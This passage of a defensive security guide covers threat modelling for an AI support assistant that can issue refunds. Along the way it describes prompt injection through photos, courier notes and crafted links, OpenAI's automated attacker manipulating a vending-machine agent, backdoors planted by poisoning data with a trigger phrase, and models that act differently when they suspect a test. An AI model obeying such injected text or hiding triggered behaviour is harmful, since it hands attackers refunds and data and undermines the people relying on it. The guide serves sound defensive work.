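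These attacks were all fixed in advance, however. Narisetty and colleagues point to an earlier study of twelve defences that relied on warnings, training or detection. Most had reportedly stopped almost every attack, but when researchers designed attacks for each defence, they beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues then tried their own attack on Progent, a system that checks tool calls from outside the model. Progent had cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the new attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But the agent also completed far fewer of its proper tasks, 27% instead of 45%, and Narisetty and colleagues accept that their attack may have been weak.

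*INFUSE* (2026), by contrast, tested adapted versions of Progent and CaMeL on a coding agent and found no measurable security gain from either. The Progent version also cut useful work by 64–75% on three of the four models with measurements. The agent wrote free-form shell commands instead of calling tools with a fixed format, which may explain much of the result, because a valid refund is much easier to define than a valid command. The support assistant is in a better position, provided that nobody gives it a general-purpose tool.

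### Do the existing methods suffice?

AWS and the security company Sophos think teams can mostly use their existing methods. AWS stresses that the model is "only one portion of a larger workload", in which stolen passwords and ordinary injection attacks matter as much as ever. Sophos applies STRIDE to the infrastructure, the interface and the model in turn. But both accept that something is new. AWS mentions unpredictable outputs, and Sophos says a trained model blurs the line between a database and a set of instructions. Sophos also has trouble placing prompt injection, listing it under spoofing, tampering and information disclosure at different points.

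Microsoft's February 2026 post argues that generative AI breaks the assumptions of methods developed for predictable software, and that threats should be prioritised by impact rather than likelihood. Cheah, writing for Infosecurity Magazine in August 2026, goes further, saying security teams can no longer rely on the older methods. Cheah's main reason is that a parameterised query gives a definite assurance, while any assurance about prompt injection is statistical.

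Microsoft and Cheah also keep much of traditional threat modelling. Microsoft says that AI systems need the traditional methods plus new ones, and its first piece of advice is to map where untrusted data enters, which trust boundaries have always been used to do. Cheah keeps the Manifesto's four questions and adds newer frameworks to help answer them, such as MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, for "What can go wrong?"

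Microsoft overstates the contrast with traditional threat modelling when it says the older approach assumes teams can remove risks completely, since accepting a risk has long been a standard option. Its point about harm without an attacker is stronger. If a shop's assistant tells a customer that the returns period is 60 days when it is 30, nobody has attacked anything, and none of the six STRIDE types fits. GTKlondike treats invented facts as a known limitation to plan around, not a vulnerability, though that distinction may not matter to a shop that has to honour the 60 days.

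The two sides agree on most of what a team should do when threat modelling. They disagree more about when the team can consider a threat dealt with, and on that point Microsoft and Cheah seem right. AWS's example mitigations include input filtering and a permission check that doesn't depend on the prompt. The filter makes a successful injection less likely, but only the permission check still protects the shop after one succeeds. A team used to SQL injection could easily list only input filtering and consider the threat dealt with.

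## Which model does the feature use?

The security team needs more than a brand name from the engineer building the shop's support assistant, because two features that both "use Claude" may differ in version, settings, safeguards and training. Each difference makes some attacks easier or harder.

The security team at Fullstory, a company that analyses how people use websites, asks more detailed questions about its own features. According to Fullstory's *Rethinking security*, it wants to know whether engineers built a model from scratch or adapted one, how they tuned and tested it, how often they will retrain it, and which software libraries it relies on. A reviewer at the shop can start with five entries:

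| What to record | Threat it opens or closes |
|---|---|
| Provider, exact version and settings | A fixed version keeps test results valid until it retires. A name that always leads to the newest model can make them worthless overnight |
| Closed or open weights | Anyone can practise attacks offline on open weights. Closed weights force an attacker to send queries |
| Fine-tuning, and on whose data | Private training records can turn up in answers, and people who wrote training records can plant behaviour |
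| Input types | Images and audio can carry instructions past a filter that reads only typed text |
| Where the weights came from, and how the team checks them | A malicious file can run code on the server, and altered weights can hide a backdoor |

The shop's assistant accepts photographs, so a customer can write an instruction on a piece of card and photograph it next to the broken mug. If the shop screens only typed messages for suspicious phrases, its filter won't check the words on the card. A voice message could get past the filter in the same way. If a feature needs only text, the team can refuse all other files.

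### What an attacker can practise on

Anyone can download a model with open weights and run it privately. An attacker can use the weights to calculate which small change to a text would make a particular output more likely, make that change and repeat this thousands of times. Nobody else sees the failed attempts, and no rate limit applies. If the shop used such a model, an attacker could run it with a guess at the shop's system prompt and an imitation of its "issue refund" tool, then revise a courier's note until it reliably triggered a refund.

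An attacker can reach a closed model only through its interface, so every attempt costs money and may leave a record. But the shop may not hold that record, because the attacker can open an account with the same provider, practise there, and send the shop only the attack that worked.

OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, works without calculating anything from the target model's weights. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) explains that it sends a prompt, watches the response and tries again. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of indirect prompt injection scenarios that it hadn't trained on. OpenAI then tested it on an AI-run vending machine in its office. After practising in simulation, GPT-Red cut the price of one item to 50 cents, listed an expensive item at the same price and cancelled another customer's order. Few attackers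 have OpenAI's computing budget, and the company hasn't released GPT-Red. Still, closed weights seem to make attacks slower and more expensive without preventing them.

An attacker can also try to copy a closed model by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This is a form of model extraction. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls the unauthorised version "illicit distillation". If the shop uses a standard model, an attacker gains little from the assistant that a paid account wouldn't provide. If the shop has trained its own variant, a competitor could benefit from that work, and an attacker would have an approximate copy to practise on. Limiting each user's queries slows copying.

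Open weights also help defenders, because the model file on the shop's server stays the same until the shop replaces it, and the team can test it as freely as an attacker can. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), reporting on the International AI Safety Report, notes that people can adapt open models to get around their built-in controls. An attacker who does this changes only their own copy, which doesn't affect the shop unless the shop downloads it.

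### Where the weights came from

Many older model files use pickle, a format for saving data in the programming language Python. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python runs while loading it, so a malicious file can run an attacker's code before anyone uses the model. Fullstory's team asks what such a backdoor would give an attacker access to. At the shop, it might be the credentials for the order API. The safetensors format avoids this problem by storing only the model's numbers and a description of their layout, but it doesn't protect against flaws in the inference server that loads the file.

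A model file in a safe format can still contain altered weights. Someone could take a popular model, train it to approve refunds whenever a message contains a certain phrase, and upload it under a similar name. Nobody would spot this by reading billions of weights, but the team can compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the one the developer publishes. The published hash should come from somewhere other than the download page, because an attacker who can replace the file there can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature is better, since it ties the file to a key that only the developer holds. The server should repeat the check each time it loads the model, in case someone swaps the file later.

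These checks won't catch poisoned training data, because the developer may sign a poisoned model in good faith. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere studied how much poisoned data an attacker needs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the training data, which would make large datasets much harder to poison.

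Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights) from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant, although the largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest. The International AI Safety Report puts the number at a few hundred, according to Help Net Security. In smaller experiments, the researchers varied the ratio of poisoned to clean data and the position of the poisoned samples, and they found the same pattern in fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new examples).

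The leading models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, so applying the result to them is an extrapolation. A stranger who poisons web pages also can't easily choose which products the backdoor will reach, let alone make it useful for getting refunds from one particular shop. This is probably a minor threat to the shop, which can do little about it except choose a developer that documents its data and limit what the model can do.

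The fine-tuning result is more worrying. If the shop trains a model on its old support chats, customers will have written about half of the training text. In theory, someone could use the same odd phrase in many chats, each time with a refund claim that staff were bound to approve, so that the trained model would associate the phrase with refunds.

### Fine-tuning on private records

Suppose the shop fine-tunes a model on 50,000 old chats so that the assistant picks up the shop's tone and policies. The chats contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. Training makes the model more likely to produce text like its examples, and the model sometimes memorises passages and repeats them. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 198 works on attacks and defences, warns that a model tuned on an organisation's data may reveal personal information, API keys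 or other proprietary data in its answers. Someone could type "My name is Helen Marsh and I live at" and see how the model continues.

Object-level authorisation can't stop a model from revealing data it memorised in training. When the model repeats the details of order 1043 from memory, the application doesn't look up a record, so it has no owner to compare with the caller. Every customer's messages also go to the same weights. The reviewer should therefore assume that any user might be able to extract anything in the training examples. Removing one customer's data later would usually mean retraining the model without it.

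The shop can avoid most of this risk by fine-tuning on invented or carefully cleaned chats and using retrieval for the facts. Records then stay in a database, where software can check permissions. If a team has to tune on private records, it should offer the model only to people allowed to see all of them.

The reviewer should also record whether the provider may train its models on the shop's traffic. Fullstory, whose features use Google's Gemini models, says that nobody trains those models on its customers' data.

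Fine-tuning can also have unexpected side effects. Help Net Security describes a model that was trained to give insecure coding advice and later produced unsafe instructions in unrelated areas. A shop that only wanted a friendlier tone should still retest its tuned model, because the developer's published results are for the weights before tuning.

### When the model changes after testing

Providers of hosted models often offer one name for a specific version and another that always points to the newest. If the shop uses the second name, the provider can replace the model without any change to the shop's code, and customers then talk to a model the team has never tested.

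Choosing the specific version is called pinning. TrustList's software directory entry *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) gives `claude-fable-5-2` as the name to use in API calls and 9 November 2027, a year after the model's launch, as the earliest date Anthropic will retire it. The reviewer should record both the name and the date, because Anthropic could retire the model any time from that date, and the shop would then have to move to another one and repeat its tests.

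A pinned model also keeps its weaknesses. According to Help Net Security, an early version of GPT-Red found a trick that fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but works less than 10% of the time on the later GPT-5.6 Sol. Pinning is still useful because it lets the team decide when to upgrade.

Upgrades can make a model worse in some respects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the company's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model sold under two names, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection, but it was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5, released in July, to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. This matters for an assistant that issues refunds, because many customers will tell it that a manager has already approved their request.

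Even a pinned name doesn't always determine which model answers. When Fable 5.2's safeguards block a request, Anthropic serves a response from Opus 4.8 if the topic is cybersecurity and from Opus 5 if it is biology, according to Help Net Security. Most questions about parcels won't trigger the safeguards, but an attacker might add text about hacking so that the older Opus 4.8 answers. The team should ask whether this substitution applies to its type of access and, if so, test the substitutes too.

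A model's settings also affect how well it resists attack. In tests by the network company Cisco, multi-turn attacks, which unfold over several messages, succeeded 88.3% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. The rate fell to 43.5% with reasoning mode on, which makes the model work through a problem before answering, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. A developer who turns reasoning off to save money may therefore make the feature easier to attack, even though the model's name stays the same. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco found no sign of this kind of variation in the public benchmarks and model cards it reviewed.

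### How to read a published robustness figure

Developers now publish prompt injection success rates for their models, but a salesperson could accurately quote very different rates for the same model, depending on the environment, the number of attempts and the safeguards. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that Anthropic has since replaced, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

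A reviewer should therefore write down what the testers attacked, how many attempts they made and which safeguards were on. It also helps to know who wrote the attacks and whether they could adapt them to the model.

Several of the current figures come from a benchmark that Anthropic developed with the AI security company Gray Swan and government institutes in the UK and the US. According to TechFeed, it uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from the July system card for Opus 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports a separate browser test. Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker with newer results, which iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* summarises.

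| Model | What the testers did | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Same benchmark | Up to 15 | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Injection through web pages, 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection, Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
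| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection by GPT-Red | Rate per attempt | 0.05% | Help Net Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Indirect injection, Gray Swan tracker | Up to 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open weights) | Same tracker | Up to 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of 400. The number of attempts explains little of the difference, since 15 independent attempts at 0.05% each would have less than a 1% chance of producing even one success. The kind of attack probably matters much more. OpenAI measured direct injections from GPT-Red, whose attacks it had used to train the model. The Gray Swan benchmark used indirect injections from other sources.

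The 0% for Opus 5 needs some caution too, since 129 tests can miss an attack that works 2% of the time. The Decoder also describes the near-immunity as applying to Anthropic's own software, and the shop will run the model in different software.

For the same reason, none of these figures measures how often an attack on the support assistant would succeed. The assistant has its own system prompt, tools and notes written by courier drivers. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat website, improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. A shop that uses the model through an API has to write its own instructions.

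Unlike a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks, attackers can also adapt to a particular target. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents through outside content. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that every model was compromised at least once.

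Customers can also keep talking to the assistant. Cisco tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with longer conversations. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with single prompts and 24.7% of the time in conversations, but the rate for Amazon's Nova Micro fell from 64.9% to 30.9%, according to SC Media. A ranking based on single prompts may therefore mislead a team building a chat feature. Some of Cisco's attacks sought hate speech or specialised advice, so its percentages aren't estimates of how often someone could obtain a refund.

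Comparing developers is even harder because they publish different tests, as VentureBeat found when it compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A newer problem is that models sometimes express suspicion that they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did so more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

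Published figures are still useful for drawing up a shortlist of models. The shop then has to attack its own assistant, using the pinned model version and the settings it plans to release.

### Is the choice of model the main defence?

In Gray Swan's tracker, attacks succeeded about 41 times as often against the worst model as against the best. Few changes to an application make that much difference, and switching models before release may take very little work. Someone at the shop might reasonably ask why the team should spend weeks on permission checks instead of buying a more robust model.

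The shop should take advantage of this. A model that gives way 94.3% of the time should not be reading strangers' text and issuing refunds. Open models generally did worse, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for another open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers also differ in how they train their models, so these results don't show that publishing the weights caused the weakness. But a team that hosts an open model itself can't rely on a provider's extra safeguards to make up for it.

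A model with a perfect score on these tests could still pay out on ordinary fraud, because the tests measure whether a model follows instructions that an attacker has planted. If a customer lies about a cracked mug, a model that follows the shop's refund policy may pay. The score also applies to only one version of the model, whereas a check in the refund service keeps working when the shop changes models.

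Cisco's researchers conclude from their tests that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model". Cisco has an interest in that conclusion because it sells products for this purpose, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which has nothing to sell, gives much the same advice.

How robust the model needs to be depends on what the feature can do. If the assistant only retrieved public help articles, the shop could tolerate a mediocre score. If it could issue refunds of any size, even a 2% attack success rate would be far too high, because an attacker could keep trying until one large refund went through. With a 50-dollar limit and a check that the order belongs to the customer, the same rate might be acceptable.

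## How is the model served?

The shop can run the same model on a provider's machines or on a server in its own office. This choice determines whether the shop has an inference server to secure, who else receives its customers' messages, and what happens when somebody floods the chat window with requests.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* describes three main ways to run a language model. A team can call someone else's model through an API, run a downloaded model, or train and deploy its own. Each option gives the team more control than the one before, and more to defend.

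| Arrangement | What the team controls | What it must trust | What an attacker gains by breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a hosted model API | The application, the text it sends and the key it uses | The provider's servers, staff and promises about customers' data | With the team's key, free use of the model. Inside the provider, the prompts of many customers |
| Operating an existing model | Also the inference server, its machine and its network | The weights' developer and the makers of the server software | Free computing, the prompts in memory and a foothold in the team's network |
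| Training its own model | Also the training data and the training process | The sources of the data and the training tools | Also the weights, any private records in them and a chance to plant behaviour |

The blog adds that a team operating a model for customers has to supply safety tools itself, while a team calling someone else's model has to worry about the information it discloses in each call. This is roughly right, but callers need safety tools too, because no provider's filter enforces the shop's refund policy.

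### AWS's five scopes

AWS sorts AI projects into scopes by how much of the model and its data an organisation owns. Its post *Securing generative AI* separates buying generative AI (Scopes 1 and 2) from building with it (Scopes 3 to 5). The examples below come from the current version of the scopes, the *AI Security Scoping Matrix*.

| Scope | What the organisation does | Example | What it controls |
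|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Consumer app | Uses a public AI service on the standard terms | An employee asks a chatbot for marketing ideas | Its own data |
| 2. Enterprise app | Buys software with AI features under a business contract | A scheduling tool drafts meeting agendas | Its own data and some settings |
| 3. Pre-trained model | Builds an application on someone else's model | A support chatbot uses Claude and the company's documents | The application and its data |
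| 4. Fine-tuned model | Trains someone else's model further on its own data | A model summarises patient records | Also the tuning data and the tuned model |
| 5. Self-trained model | Trains a model from scratch | A media supplier builds a model for slow-motion video | Everything |

The matrix covers five disciplines for each of these scopes: governance and compliance, legal and privacy, risk management, controls, and resilience. In Scopes 1 and 2, most of the work is reading contracts and assessing the supplier. AWS recommends that teams in Scopes 3 to 5 threat model the application themselves.

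The shop's assistant belongs in Scope 3, or in Scope 4 if the shop fine-tunes the model on old chats. The third part of AWS's *Securing generative AI* includes both teams that host a pre-trained model and teams that call one as a service in Scope 3, so the scope alone doesn't show how the model is served. AWS notes that teams hosting a model have to check the weights for tampering, while a provider should do this for teams that call one as a service. The shop should therefore record both its AWS scope and which arrangement in Shostack's list it uses. Since the assistant can issue refunds, AWS's separate *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* also applies. Its four scopes are based on how far a system can act without people.

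To find the remaining threats, the team can follow one message along the serving path, from the customer's browser to the logs.

### Client and backend: who holds the provider's key?

The provider of a hosted model identifies the shop by an API key and bills the key's owner. The quickest way to build a chat window is to put this key in the website's code and let each customer's browser call the provider directly. This works well in a demonstration, but it gives the key to every visitor, because anyone can use the browser's developer tools to read the requests it sends. Hiding the key in a mobile app only delays an attacker a little.

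With the key, an attacker can bypass the assistant and use the model for anything, at the shop's expense. The shop's login, rate limits and system prompt don't apply, because the attacker's requests don't go through its software. The key may also give access to files that the shop has stored with the provider.

The key belongs on the shop's backend, the software on its own servers that receives the customer's message and calls the model. AWS compares this to a database, where a company lets its application send queries but doesn't let users connect to the database server. AWS's example policy allows an application to invoke only one named endpoint and one named model, so someone who steals that permission can't do much else with it. Some voice features need a direct connection between browser and provider for speed. If the provider supports it, the backend can issue a token for that connection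 that expires after a few minutes.

Moving the key isn't enough if the backend forwards whatever the browser sends. If the browser sends the system prompt, the model name and the maximum answer length, an attacker can edit all three, replacing the shop's instructions and choosing the most expensive model. The backend should accept only the customer's message and attachments, and set everything else itself.

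Keys shouldn't go in the system prompt either. AWS advises teams to assume that users can see the entire prompt, so a key there is about as exposed as one in the website's code.

### The gateway: what does one break-in expose?

Some teams put a model gateway between their backend and the models. The gateway gives applications one format for calling many providers, and companies use it to manage keys and costs centrally, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*. If one provider is down, the gateway can send the request to another.

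A gateway that reaches every provider needs a key for each one, so a single break-in can expose all the keys. The design questions are who can connect to the gateway, what credentials it holds and what else the machine it runs on can reach. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports that LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that companies commonly use to reach OpenAI and Anthropic, had several serious problems in 2026.

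*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz scanned LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication. The exact count was 294 of 3,074, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026).

Wiz investigated whether an intruder with LiteLLM's master key could do more than run up a bill. LiteLLM let administrators write their own content filters as code, and Wiz found that anyone with the key could use this feature to run commands with full control of the gateway's machine. In tests, Wiz used that access to obtain the cloud account's credentials, which opened a way into the rest of the system.

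NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* describes a flaw in how LiteLLM checked callers' keys. LiteLLM pasted the key into the text of a database query, which allowed SQL injection. Even if the master key was strong, a stranger could send a specially written "key" and read the gateway's database, and perhaps change it. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* quotes a security company's co-founder as saying that the default configuration was vulnerable. On 8 May, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. In June, it added a second LiteLLM flaw, which let attackers run commands.

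LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaffer, are more cautious about the damage. They write in *Security Update* that the practical impact depends on the network, the database's permissions and what the database stores. This is a fair point and useful at the design stage. If only the shop's backend can connect to the gateway, a stranger on the internet can't send it the malicious key.

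Keeping the gateway off the internet wouldn't have helped with the third problem. On 24 March, someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the public index of Python packages. They were available for about 40 minutes and appear to have contained code that collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Teams that installed LiteLLM during that time without specifying a version could have received one. The official container image, a ready-made package of the gateway and its dependencies, was safe because it used fixed versions.

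LiteLLM told users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or a later release once LiteLLM had verified one. Dholakia and Jaffer list versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as vulnerable to the SQL injection, so a team that pinned 1.82.6 in March avoided the poisoned packages but not the injection flaw. A team that pins a version still has to watch for security notices and be ready to upgrade within hours.

In October, *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported two more flaws, found by the security company Check Point, that could let attackers steal provider keys, among other things. This record shows that a gateway is a valuable target. It doesn't show that LiteLLM is worse than its competitors, since popular software attracts more attackers and researchers. A company with ten features and four providers may reasonably accept the risk in return for one place to revoke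 keys and cap spending. The shop has one feature and one provider, so it probably doesn't need a gateway.

### The inference server: who can connect to it?

If the shop runs its own model, the backend sends the context window to an inference server. Many of these servers began as tools for one person on one computer, where a login would have been inconvenient.

Ollama, a popular example, accepts requests only from the machine it runs on by default. A developer can change one setting to let a backend on another machine reach it, but if no firewall blocks outside connections, anyone on the internet can then use it. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. An attacker can use these machines to write spam or phishing messages while the owner pays for the electricity.

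About 56% of these hosts were on networks of telecom firms, including home internet providers, and 36% appeared in only one observation, so they aren't all run by careless companies. About 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity. SentinelLABS also found that over 48% of hosts advertised support for tool calls, which it considers the most serious risk. That figure may exaggerate the danger, because a model can output a tool call without any software executing it. At the shop, a stranger who reached the inference server could get the model to output "issue refund", but no refund would be issued, because the backend, not the inference server, executes tool calls.

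Leaks from the server's memory are a more immediate concern. In May 2026, Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) described an Ollama flaw that let anyone who could connect to a server read its memory with three API calls and no login. Cyera put the number of Ollama servers on the internet at about 300,000, well above SentinelLABS's count, though the two came from different scans. The memory could contain users' messages, system prompts and environment variables, according to GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), which reposts Cyera's findings. Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to a program, and developers often keep passwords in them.

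If the shop runs its backend and Ollama on one machine and starts both with the same settings, including the credential for the order API, the flaw would reveal customers' conversations and could also reveal that credential, which can be used to read their orders. If the inference server has its own machine, only the credentials it needs, and a firewall that admits only the backend, an attacker has to break into the backend first. The backend should also authenticate itself to the server, since the label printer from the earlier example may be on the same network.

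A provider would handle all this for the shop, including urgent patches at weekends. But the shop would have to send customers' messages to another company, and a break-in there could affect the shop too. The hosted API is probably the safer choice for a small team without someone to maintain an inference server. A hospital that already runs its own servers and can't let records leave the building might choose differently.

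### The cache: who else can receive this answer?

If the shop caches answers, the team has to decide which requests count as the same, and a mistake can undo an authorisation check that worked correctly.

Caching replies can expose one customer's data to another. For example, customer 88 asks "Where is my parcel?" The order service checks that the order belongs to customer 88, and the assistant replies with the delivery address. If the software caches that reply under the text of the question, customer 91 can later ask the same question and receive customer 88's address, because the software returns the cached reply without looking up an order or checking who owns it. Caches that match similar wording make this more likely, since "Has my package arrived?" may return the same reply.

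A shared cache can also spread a wrong answer. An attacker might persuade the assistant over several messages that the returns period is 365 days, and then ask, "How long do I have to return something?" If the software stores the answer under that last message alone, without the earlier conversation, the next customer who asks the same question will get the same wrong answer.

The shop can avoid both problems by sharing only answers that it produced from public help articles and a single question, without earlier conversation or customer data. For any other answer, the software should either include the customer's identity in the cache key (the label it stores the answer under) or not cache the answer.

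Inference servers often have another cache, which stores the model's intermediate calculations for the beginning of a prompt. When a later prompt begins with the same text, the server reuses those calculations and replies sooner. Customers don't receive each other's text, but a fast reply can reveal that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening. An attacker has to guess that opening exactly, so this is a small risk for questions about parcels. It matters more if prompts begin with something short and sensitive, such as a diagnosis. The team can ask a provider whether customers share this cache or, if it runs its own server, separate the cache by user.

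### Logs: who keeps the prompts, and for how long?

By the time the customer reads the reply, the backend, the gateway and the provider may each have stored a copy of the conversation. Deleting the shop's copy doesn't delete the others.

A provider may keep prompts for a while to investigate abuse, and some customers' contracts may allow other uses. AWS suggests asking the supplier of an enterprise application whether it trains on customers' data, whether customers can opt out, and whether it shares the data with other companies, such as a model provider. These questions suit a model provider too, and the shop should also ask how long the provider keeps prompts and which of its staff can read them. If the shop reaches a model through a cloud company's service, AWS advises checking the terms of both the service and the model's developer.

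The shop can limit what the provider retains by sending it less data. The order record may contain a phone number, part of a card number and an internal fraud score, none of which the model needs to answer a question about where a parcel is. AWS uses the fraud score as an example of a field to remove at retrieval, because the model may reveal it even when instructed not to. Removing the field also keeps it out of the provider's logs.

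The shop's own logs are harder to decide on. AWS's *Threat modeling for generative AI applications* tells teams to weigh the pros and cons of logging, because the decision affects how well they can investigate an incident. If the shop doesn't log the text of the courier's note, nobody may be able to work out why the assistant issued a strange refund, but logging it creates another store of private messages to protect. The shop might keep the text for two weeks, with access for a few named people, and keep a shorter record of each tool call, with its amount and the customer's number, for a year.

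### What a flood of requests costs

Cloudflare's *De-risking the AI rollout* calls an attack that runs up the token bill "denial of wallet". The basic cost is easy to calculate:

**hourly cost = requests per hour × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)**

Suppose a script causes 36,000 calls to the model an hour, or ten a second. Each call has 20,000 input tokens, perhaps from a long attachment, and 1,000 output tokens. If the provider charges 4 dollars per million input tokens and 20 dollars per million output tokens, each call costs 8 cents for input and 2 cents for output. The attack costs the shop 3,600 dollars an hour. If it starts on Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours, the bill is 216,000 dollars.

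The prices are assumptions for the example, and the team should replace them with the provider's current prices for its pinned model. Models that reason before answering usually produce extra tokens that the customer never sees, and providers generally charge for them as output.

In this example, the input makes up 80% of the cost. Halving the maximum length of an answer would save only 10%, while halving the input would save 40%. A limit on attachment size is therefore more useful here than a limit on answer length.

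A token budget limits how many tokens each customer can use in a given period. Suppose the shop allows each customer 200,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens an hour, which cost at most $1. The table compares this budget with a limit of 20 messages an hour, where each message can trigger five model calls of the size above.

| Limit per customer | Most that one account can cost per hour | Accounts needed to cost the shop 3,600 dollars an hour |
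|---|---|---|
| None | At least 3,600 dollars | 1 |
| 20 messages | 10 dollars | 360 |
| Token budget | 1 dollar | 3,600 |

The limit on messages is also less dependable than the token budget. If an attacker finds a way to send 200,000 input tokens with each call, 20 messages cost 82 dollars, but the token budget still stops the account at 1 dollar. Honest customers should rarely reach that budget. A conversation about a cracked mug might take three calls, each with 3,000 input and 200 output tokens, and the budget allows about 16 such conversations an hour.

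The backend has to reserve enough tokens for the prompt and the longest answer it will allow before each call, and return the unused ones afterwards. If it subtracts tokens only once the answer arrives, an attacker can send hundreds of requests at once and all of them will pass the quota check.

An attacker can open many accounts, so the shop also needs a spending limit for the whole feature. But if that limit is 200 dollars an hour, 200 accounts could use it all and leave every other customer without an assistant. Cloudflare describes this loss of access as part of the attack. The shop has to decide in advance what customers will see when the limit is reached, such as the help articles and a contact form, and who will get an alert when spending reaches half the limit.

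If the shop runs its own inference server, a flood of requests slows the assistant instead of raising the bill, unless the shop has set its cloud account to rent more machines automatically. In that case, the shop needs to limit how many machines the account can rent.

The backend's budgets don't limit someone who has stolen the provider's key, because that person's requests don't pass through the backend. The shop should therefore also set a spending limit with the provider, if the provider offers one that stops requests rather than just sending an email.

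## Which interfaces can an attacker reach?

The team needs a list of interfaces, meaning every place where text can enter the context window and every place where the model's output can go. A list of endpoints and their callers leaves out people like the courier's driver, whose note the model reads.

The team lists the interfaces in three groups: direct inputs, indirect inputs and outputs. For each interface, the team records who can write to it, whether they have to log in, and what reads it next. The last entry is needed to work out how far an attacker's text can travel.

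### Direct inputs

A direct input is something a user sends to the feature, such as a message in a chat box, a parameter in an API request or an uploaded file. These inputs are easy to find, but it's harder to work out who wrote their contents, since the sender isn't always the author.

Suppose the shop puts an "Ask about this order" link in its delivery emails. The link opens the chat window and sends the question contained at the end of the web address. An attacker can make a similar link with a different question and email it to customer 88. If customer 88 clicks it, the website sends the attacker's text as a chat message under customer 88's login.

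Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw of this kind in the enterprise search of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. Researchers at the security company combined it with two ordinary web flaws so that a single click on a link could expose emails, meeting details and files. According to The Next Web, the link led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so link filters were unlikely to flag it. The shop can avoid the problem by taking only an order number from the link and letting the customer type the question.

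Uploaded files need the same care, so the entry for attachments should name the file's author as well as the customer.

### Indirect inputs

Indirect inputs, such as emails, web pages, retrieved documents, stored memory and tool results, reach the model without the user writing or uploading them. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes indirect injection as one of the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to the company.

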